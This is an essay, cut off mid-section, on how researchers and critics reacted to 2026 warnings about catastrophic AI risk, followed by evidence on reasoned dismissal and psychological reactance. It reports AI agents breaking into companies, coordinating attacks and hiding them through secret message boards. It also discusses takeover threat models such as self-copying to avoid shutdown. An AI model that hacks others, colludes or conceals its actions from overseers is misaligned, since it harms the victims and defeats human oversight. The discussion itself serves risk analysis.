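Then AI agents began to break into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face came to light in late July 2026, and *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. In late August, outside investigators reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack, and had planned it and its cover-up on message boards they had secretly built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

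In July, after the first reports, the 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It mentions neither extinction nor a pause, which left signatories much room to disagree, as their personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google began with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity" and asked for assurances that the technology would serve the public interest, close to what ethics researchers had wanted in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed.

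### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so his job was to make models more capable. Over seven posts he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this wasn't a marketing stunt, and that senior people who sound measured in the press express fear in private. According to Chivers (2026) in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon also complained that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

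People had resigned over safety before, and Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable exits or mass statements since 2023. Coxon's thread drew about 169 million views within a week, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, according to the developer blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, said the thread spread partly because "fear sells" and partly because of timing, since a fairly ordinary resignation had come in a very different environment.

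His colleagues also agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, said concern generally rises with seniority. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more of these posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the worry common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said the same of researchers he knew. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no probability for literal extinction but called the pace of development terrifying. Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic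 researcher’s human extinction warning*.

In these posts, several named insiders at three companies confirmed Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, but the posts, like the July signatures, cannot show what share of insiders agree. Coxon's claim about what AI might do needs other evidence.

### Replies that the evidence is weak

Marcus made the same distinction. He thought Coxon was in a good position to testify about the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accepted that many people there really believe their technology could be lethal. But he saw little reason to think they understand how the world works beyond their technical specialty. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he argued, somebody would still have to explain how that would lead to everyone's death. He said he had never seen anyone from the "Doomer" camp do this with any sophistication, and that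 they knew nothing about how wars work.

The demand for a specific mechanism is fair but hard to satisfy. People who warn of catastrophe seem evasive if they leave the mechanism vague, but seem to be writing fiction if they describe one in detail. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes an AI that releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes the passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* under the heading "Really? Really?". Krueger had complained in 2023 that people find it easy to dismiss the worry because no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone.

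Pinker's target was Scott Alexander, not Coxon. Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario, puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, and had challenged Pinker to a public debate for money. Pinker declined, sensibly, because competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He also points out that 2027, the year the forecasters thought most likely, was about six weeks away. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the extermination in the passage he quotes happens in 2030. Still, he is right that a forecast with dates should lose credit if the dates pass without the predicted events.

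The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, gave the most specific technical reply. An AI agent, he explains, is an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. Millions of developers use such agents safely. The summer's attacks involved agents with four unusual features:

- The developers gave them hacking tools and information.
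- The underlying model had lost the guardrails that make it refuse dangerous requests.
- Few or no checks limited the actions that the program would carry out.
- They ran for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision, and their instructions were never to give up.

Newport concludes that the danger comes from this particular set-up, and that companies could abandon it with almost no loss of revenue. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that scaling up language models won't be enough, and that the idea of AI improving itself is a way to avoid technical detail.

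Newport's account of the attacks is useful, but his confidence about the limits of language models was badly timed. Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that, in the same week, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" and revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. These results make it difficult to describe self-improvement as a story with no technical content, though they don't show that AI can improve itself without limit. Newport's remedy is also closer to the insiders' than his tone suggests, since he and they both want companies to stop racing toward unsupervised agents.

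Three weeks later, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He argued that the rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test software. In the same interview he also engaged in source derogation, calling Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism "super toxic", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Security experts whom Scientific American consulted made a calmer version of the same case. They said the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic, as Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

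### Replies that the story serves the industry

The argument that ethics researchers had made in 2023 came back strongly. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) aimed it less at Coxon than at Altman, Amodei and Musk, who had called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. She thought it a waste of time to guess what they really believe. Whatever their motives, she argued, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms that AI already causes, and it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

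The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for the terms of the debate. He says that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the companies now believe it themselves. He is dismayed that journalists asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Like Kak three years earlier, he cares most about who gets to count as an expert, and he cites Bender on the same point. He calls Coxon and Hubinger foot soldiers but concedes that nobody can say this of Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

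Marcus combines this complaint with his doubts about the evidence. He thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading companies richer, because investors hear that AI might kill everyone and conclude that it must be powerful.

These critics make several charges, some better supported than others. The crudest is that insiders invent the danger to raise their company's value. Coxon's case counts against this, because he told Axios that he quit two months before his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). The fall in AI shares during that week of warnings, which Lennard herself notes, also counts against it, at least over the short run. The charge fits executives better than departing employees, because executives still own their shares.

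Later evidence also counts against Nature's claim that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found that many lawmakers began calling for regulation after Coxon's thread, and that investors and lobbying groups with ties to the AI industry worked hard to discredit the warnings. It would be strange for them to do so if the warnings served their interests. But interests within the industry differ, and a rule that burdens a small start-up might suit a large company.

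The New York legislator Alex Bores suggested that what companies lobby for is a better test of their sincerity. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Axios, which quotes him, also reports OpenAI's response that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

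### Attacks on Coxon himself

Some replies had nothing to do with AI. Marcus disagreed with Coxon but defended him against them. He had seen false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which he thought might come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. He had also seen a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a post by the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Even if six weeks is right for Anthropic, Coxon had previously spent more than two years at OpenAI.

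Goertzel's version is more serious because he gives reasons. He objects to the popular story, in which a programmer looks at his own work and becomes alarmed, but he doesn't dispute Coxon's ability or sincerity. Goertzel writes that Coxon had been a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and reportedly received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation close to effective altruism, though Goertzel admits that the exact sum is "online gossip". On this account, Coxon was worried about AI before he trained a large model, and he chose his moment for effect.

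If this is accurate, Coxon's alarm would not be independent evidence of something frightening inside the labs, because he arrived with it. It doesn't affect what he reported about his colleagues, which they confirmed themselves. Ian Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) goes further and attacks the community behind the warnings. It accuses the rationalists, the online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky, of abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and argues that this history matters when the movement's former members ask for public trust on AI. The history may well matter for trust, but Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki did not get their views on neural networks from that community.

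Johnston tried to measure this kind of hostility. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each spiked right after the resignation. He traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-funded political groups, and some to people with no known ties. He openly sides with the people under attack, and he searched for hostile posts, so his numbers can't show how common hostility was. But they suggest that political operatives, investors and commentators wrote much of the loudest abuse, so that week on X may not be a good sample of what engineers think.

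### Replies that accepted the warning

In the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle compared the summer's reports to cockroaches, because when you see one, there are usually more. He saw the incidents as a reason for fear and aggressive regulation. Unlike Coxon's argument, his relies on public events, so readers don't have to trust anyone's account of private conversations.

Some people accepted the warning but were no friendlier to those who gave it. Zeteo's editors believed the insiders but mocked them, asking what had taken them so long and whether producing a plan for alignment wasn't Hubinger's job. When Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, they asked if he would still feel that way after the company went public. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which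 Anthropic would keep building. paddo concluded that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts.

### What changed, and which objections survived

In 2015 researchers could say that the people warning about AI didn't understand the technology. By September 2026 those people included OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Critics then changed their complaint. Marcus and Ball now object that the insiders understand the technology but know little about other subjects, such as war, politics and the history of their own industry. This objection is more interesting because the last steps of the argument, from a machine that escapes control to the end of humanity, are outside the expertise of people who train models, and of most critics too.

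In 2015 Ng could call the whole subject remote, but skeptics now have to explain the incidents that have happened. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes and Newport blames reckless set-ups. They are partly right, since the UN panel also named the environment as one of the three causes of the Hugging Face breach. But a leaky sandbox does harm only when something inside gets out. Better sandboxes would contain agents that coordinate an attack and then plan how to hide it, but they would not remove the underlying problem.

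The objection about timing still stands, but it is weaker. Newport still thinks superintelligence is many innovations away, and he may be right, but he can no longer support this by pointing to how little current systems do. Critics also ask for a credible route from a computer break-in to extinction. This objection is stronger, and nothing that happened in the summer of 2026 provided such a route. It does not rule out lesser catastrophes, and several of the critics who press it hardest expect serious harm from AI anyway.

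The ethics researchers' complaint about attention and power has weakened the least. It never depended on the technology being weak, so stronger technology doesn't refute it, and the insiders' prominence in September 2026 is what Kak and Bender had objected to. A newer complaint is that people who say they fear AI threatens everyone's lives continue to build it. Coxon shares this complaint, as do Newport and the editors of Zeteo, who agree on very little else.

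## How much of the rejection is reasoned disagreement?

The simplest explanation of why many researchers reject warnings about catastrophic AI risk is that they have considered the argument and found it weak. If so, their rejection needs no special psychological explanation. Whether this explanation holds depends on how good their objections are and whether they understand the argument.

In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their views. Field later transcribed 42 of the interviews, used a language model to extract the main objections, and turned the top nine into survey statements. These include the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. All of these are claims about AI that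 evidence can support or weaken. But people who agree to an interview on this subject are probably more patient than their colleagues, and Field was looking for arguments, so the survey statements would have left out any insults.

### The main objections and how they stand now

"There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one of Field's respondents wrote of the passage they read. For a long time that was close to true, and the standard reply was unsatisfying. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* limits its argument to agents that beat the best humans at some powerful skill such as science or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them. On that definition, the good behavior of weaker systems is little evidence about the dangerous ones. The logic is fine, but it meant critics couldn't check whether such a system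 would be dangerous until one existed.

The incidents of 2026 have weakened this objection more than any other. Critics such as Newport and LeCun now dispute what the incidents mean, which is different from saying there is no evidence.

A related objection is that nobody can forecast this sort of thing, but there is a track record to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others superforecasters, who have an excellent record of short-range prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across four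 measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a program that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

Skepticism about extrapolating AI progress therefore has a poor record. The objection still carries weight against the later steps of the argument, because people can measure test scores over time, but nobody has comparable data on how often AI systems take over from their makers.

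Other critics point to physical limits. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI acting alone can do none of these. People supply its power, chips and networks, they argue, so a superintelligence would presumably preserve us. It could manage without us only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Since robotics advances more slowly than software, they expect this to take a long time and give people many chances to step in. Three of the four work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, so their disagreement can't come from ignorance of the field.

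The best reply is that an AI that depends on human labor has a reason to keep people alive but no obvious reason to let them govern. Carlsmith lists ways an AI without robots could get people to work for it, including payment, persuasion and blackmail. Richards and colleagues dispute the risk of extinction, while Carlsmith's conclusion concerns disempowerment, so both could be right.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the premises of the checkpoint argument and test them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.) They don't trust any checkpoint that comes after superintelligence exists, because such a system would foresee an attempt to switch it off and would have copied itself elsewhere. This reply succeeds largely because of how superintelligence is defined. If the word means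 being far better than humans at virtually everything, human plans to stop such a system will look feeble, but a critic can answer that no machine will fit the definition soon.

Their doubts about earlier checkpoints are stronger. To stop in time, people must recognize that they are about to build something dangerous, but developers often fail to predict what a new model can do. People must also cooperate, and no leading lab joined the pause proposed in 2023.

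In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the extinction scenario by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" In 2026 it took outside investigators to reveal the OpenAI agents' secret message boards, though they did so long before the agents could operate without people. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", but the insiders complain that companies are racing to build one. The physical part of the objection has held up better, because power stations and chip factories still need people.

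Some critics think the danger lies in human failings such as carelessness, greed and gullibility, and that fixing those would also deal with any existential risk. Newport's account of the summer's attacks fits this view, because people chose every feature of the set-up he describes. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this view is trivially true and gives no guidance if every disaster with a human decision behind it counts as human failing. Working out which failings matter most may require studying the scenarios that these critics want to set aside.

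The ethics researchers objected in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and this objection does not depend on how likely extinction is. Swoboda and colleagues test four claims about such talk: that it encourages investment in AI and lets executives dominate the debate, both of which Nature's editorial had suggested, that it helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and that it draws legislators toward systems that don't exist yet. They ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the objection implies. They conclude that the objection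 lacks support.

Their evidence shows that present harms still got attention, but not how much more they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, and Richards and colleagues give a good example. Limits on publishing models openly might help prevent a rogue AI, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. The events of 2026 have blurred the objection's contrast between present and future harms, because loss of control is a present harm once agents break into companies.

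Richards and colleagues also compare the argument to Pascal's wager, the idea that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation should outweigh every other concern. The comparison is a good objection to people who rely on a tiny probability of an infinite loss, but not to someone who puts the risk at 5%, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

### Two standards of evidence

Many of these disputes are about what should count as evidence. In *More is different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety from a philosophy approach. Engineers start from existing or past systems and work on problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems. They are willing to consider thought experiments implausible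 for any current system and to reason about abstractions without knowing many details.

Suppose a coding agent makes a mistake and deletes the log file that recorded it. An engineer would measure how often this happens, try to fix it and check whether the next model does it more. Someone using the philosophical approach would ask what a far more capable agent would do if it also gained from hiding its mistakes. The engineering approach has a long record of success, but engineers may respond too late if the agent hides the failure. The philosophical approach can anticipate problems earlier, but a mistake in the reasoning may go unnoticed for years because nobody can test the steps.

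A researcher who accepts only the engineering standard can reject the case for catastrophe without refuting any one premise. That is still a reasoned position, and some people who work on AI risk share part of it. Carlsmith admits that his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it already. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel says the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the investment they attracted, though he thinks work on AI matters a great deal for the long-term future.

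Gates also found that the researchers in the interviews preferred technical material to philosophical material. By 2026, however, an engineer no longer needs the philosophy approach to take loss of control seriously. Steinhardt's engineers look for existing problems that could get worse, and agents that evade oversight are now one of them.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

Because the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises multiply, doubting only two of them can shrink his conclusion drastically. These were his figures in 2021, in order:

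0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to rate the same premises, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares their median answers with his. The last column below keeps four of Carlsmith's figures and uses the superforecasters' lower ones for the other two.

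| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith with two premises lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 40% |
| Some seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 25% |
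| The problem grows until humanity has lost power | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **0.25%** |

Lowering the probabilities of two premises cuts the estimate to about a twentieth of its original size, or one chance in 400. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful agents are coming, that companies will want them and that alignment will be hard. They doubted that the damage would become enormous and, above all, that it would end in human disempowerment. Carlsmith has some sympathy with these doubts. He agrees that there is a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human power.

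The table also shows why rapid progress in AI need not persuade a skeptic. If the events of 2026 made someone certain of the first two premises, Carlsmith's 5.1% would rise only to 9.9%, and the lowered version only to about 0.5%. The summer's incidents matter more for the fourth premise, but they could raise or lower its probability. Carlsmith doubted that premise partly because he hoped that early failures would serve as warnings and that people would respond. The breach of Hugging Face was such a warning, so the fourth premise now depends on how people respond to it.

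Some people who are more worried object to multiplying the probabilities of many premises. People hesitate to give any premise 99%, so each additional premise tends to lower the result. Hawthorne and co-authors analyze a version with only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 25% with two premises but under 2% with six. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith's framing for asking how catastrophe could happen, when it might ask what has to go right for humanity to become safe.

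People also easily forget that the premises are correlated. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments are as likely to be competent as not. If governments are incompetent, premise four has a 90% chance of being true and premise five 70%. If they are competent, the figures are 40% and 10%. The averages are 65% and 40%, which multiply to 26%, but the true chance of both is 33.5%, because if premise four is true, governments are more likely to be incompetent, which makes premise five more likely too.

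The superforecasters' answers suggest something like this happened. Their median figures multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it above 10%. His numbers are more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding who is right.

### Does dismissal come from not knowing the argument?

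Field's survey of 111 experts is the best available evidence on what skeptics know. Respondents rated nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns. In the "controllable tool" pattern, people agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. In the "uncontrollable agent" pattern, they agreed that advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People in the "controllable tool" group also wanted AGI sooner.

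These are clusters of opinions, and Field did not sort respondents into two camps. A correlation of 0.25 is enough to link two statements in Field's main chart, so many people could hold mixed views. Opinion was also fairly moderate overall. The average answer to the statement about tools was 3.06 on a five-point scale, almost exactly neutral.

Field also found that 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a risk deserves attention and also think that the people warning loudest about it exaggerate.

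Field concludes that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. People who knew more about safety concepts did reject dismissive statements somewhat more often. Field compared responses to three such statements with familiarity with the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The nine correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.30, and even the strongest accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people agreed that researchers should be concerned, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09.

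Even these weak correlations do not show that ignorance causes dismissal. People who worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so concern may lead to familiarity. A taste for abstract argument could also lead to both concern and familiarity.

The makeup of the sample could also explain much of the observed correlation (−0.23) between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. They know the vocabulary, and their disagreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.5 standard deviations stronger than everyone else's. If their familiarity was higher by the same amount, their presence alone would create a correlation of about −0.18 (0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × 1.5), even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else.

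Field also asked respondents whether they knew the names of ideas, but people can know a name without understanding the idea, or the other way round. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation, which is much the same idea. When Field gave people a short passage to read, their views hardly changed.

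None of this shows that skeptics are well informed. Most of Field's respondents had barely heard of a central step in the argument, so it's doubtful that they had all considered the argument and rejected it. Many probably judged it by how plausible it sounds, as researchers do with most claims from outside their specialty. Busy people have to rely on this kind of reasoning, which is weak but not hostile.

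### What happened when the two sides argued at length

If dismissal came mainly from unfamiliarity, long exposure to the arguments should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was meant to encourage participants to exchange arguments, and it paid those who wrote persuasive explanations. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even the most active. The median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

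The tournament is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants may have kept their views because few of them had a proper conversation. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, wrote that "barely any arguing happened, at least in my subgroup". Others recalled waiting a week or more for replies from teammates, most of them anonymous. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

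In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting, online discussion and video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well. At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments.

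Participants also looked for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would bring the two groups closer together. They expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups had similar expectations about the technology. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

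The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future. One reader replied to the institute's summary that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to make a longer argument, so the difference may come from the position more than from the people who hold it. Another answered that long arguments about the future usually fail anyway, and that people who believe they are saving the world have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do.

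Scientists who collaborate with their opponents often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Two groups of intelligent people can therefore stay far apart after a long, polite exchange, and the skeptics' position was plainly reasoned. The result is harder to apply to engineers who dismiss the subject on social media, because nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and only two were experts in a relevant field. The worried participants were recruited through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community.

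Theory rarely persuaded the skeptics, but they said they expected to revise their estimates if evaluators found that real systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The events of 2026 come closer to that than anything they had seen in 2023. If their objection really was about evidence, their estimates should be higher now, and asking the same eleven people again would be an easy and informative test.

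Another of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. There is a good reason to care about this, since a well-informed colleague who changes position has probably learned something. But people who mainly want to agree with their colleagues would care about it too.

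## Do researchers resist because they feel pressured?

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk often come with a demand, and people can dislike a demand even when they accept the reason for it. Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to think or act. It might explain how a researcher can calmly put the chance of extinction at 5% in a survey, then get angry at a call to stop training models.

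### Brehm's theory

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: a freedom, a threat to it, a state of arousal, and an attempt to get the freedom back.

Psychological reactance depends on people believing they are free to do or think something. They must know about the freedom and feel able to use it, so a ban on training huge models takes little from a student who could never afford to train one. A command or an argument can then threaten the freedom by making it harder to use. According to Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, any attempt at persuasion threatens the listener's freedom to some extent. The threat produces an unpleasant state that pushes people to restore the freedom, and the push is stronger when they value the freedom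 more.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which underage American students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Less directly, someone who reads a message against binge drinking may start to like binge drinking more, deny that it is a problem, or attack whoever sent the message. A researcher told they must stop could likewise look for holes in the argument or call the speaker a doomer. Reactance is therefore one possible cause of attacks on the speaker, known as source derogation, though people also attack speakers for other reasons.

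An early experiment shows how odd the effect can be. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, asked female students at Duke University to rate their opinions on 15 issues on a 31-point scale. Each student then expected to write essays on five of the issues, and believed that another student would choose which side they would both argue. Before the first essay, on government aid to church-run schools, she received a note, apparently from the other student. Some notes read "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you", and others "I've decided we will both agree with this". The experimenters had written the notes, and always chose the side the student already favored.

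Students who got the polite note moved an average of 1.4 points further toward their own side, while those who got the order and expected four more like it moved 4.2 points away from theirs. In the polite group, 30% moved away from their original view, compared with 63% of those expecting more orders. The order made students retreat from an opinion they already held, so a researcher who half agrees with a warning might back away from it for the same reason.

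The students rated the sender as about equally likable and competent whichever note they had received, including the order. Sensenig and Brehm expected such reversals to be unusual. A message normally contains some good reasons that help persuade the listener, so reactance will more often weaken its effect than reverse it.

### How psychologists measure reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from results, often naming it as the cause when a message failed or backfired. That made the explanation almost impossible to refute. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI researchers by treating their hostility as proof of the theory meant to explain it.

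In a 2005 study described by Reynolds-Tylus, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen showed people messages about flossing and alcohol that threatened their freedom to varying degrees. They compared four models of reactance, in which it consisted of counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both as separate processes, or both so closely mixed that their effects can't be separated. The mixed model fitted best. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants also supported it.

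Researchers who use this approach measure three things:

- **Felt threat.** Participants rate statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."
- **Anger.** Participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel.
- **Negative thoughts.** Participants write down whatever went through their minds as they read. Coders discard feelings and irrelevant remarks, and count the thoughts that oppose the message.

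Reactance explains readers' anger only if they felt pressured first. People also get angry at messages for other reasons, such as bad grammar.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, applied part of this method to politics. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them and imagine that a campaign from the other side had contacted them. In one version, the campaigner shared information, "leaving it to you what to do with this information". In the other, the campaigner tried to change the person's opinion. Some participants read about a chatbot instead of a human. All participants then rated statements such as "The outreach threatened my freedom to choose" and "The outreach tried to pressure me".

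The attempt to persuade raised how threatened people felt by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and by 0.79 in Britain, about half a standard deviation in both. Using a chatbot raised it by only 0.19 and 0.27. People also trusted the organization less when it tried to persuade them. Their interest in having the conversation fell only slightly, by 0.23 points in Britain and by 0.18 in the United States, where the fall could have been due to chance.

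This experiment is closer to the AI dispute than most, because participants cared a lot about their issue and had not yet heard any argument. But it does not quite isolate reactance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure anger, and the persuasive version told participants that the campaigner would use "persuasion techniques" and adapt to what they said. Participants may have worried more about being tricked than about their freedom. Fransen and colleagues treat concern about deception, threats to freedom, and reluctance to change as separate motives for resisting persuasion.

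### Which words provoke it

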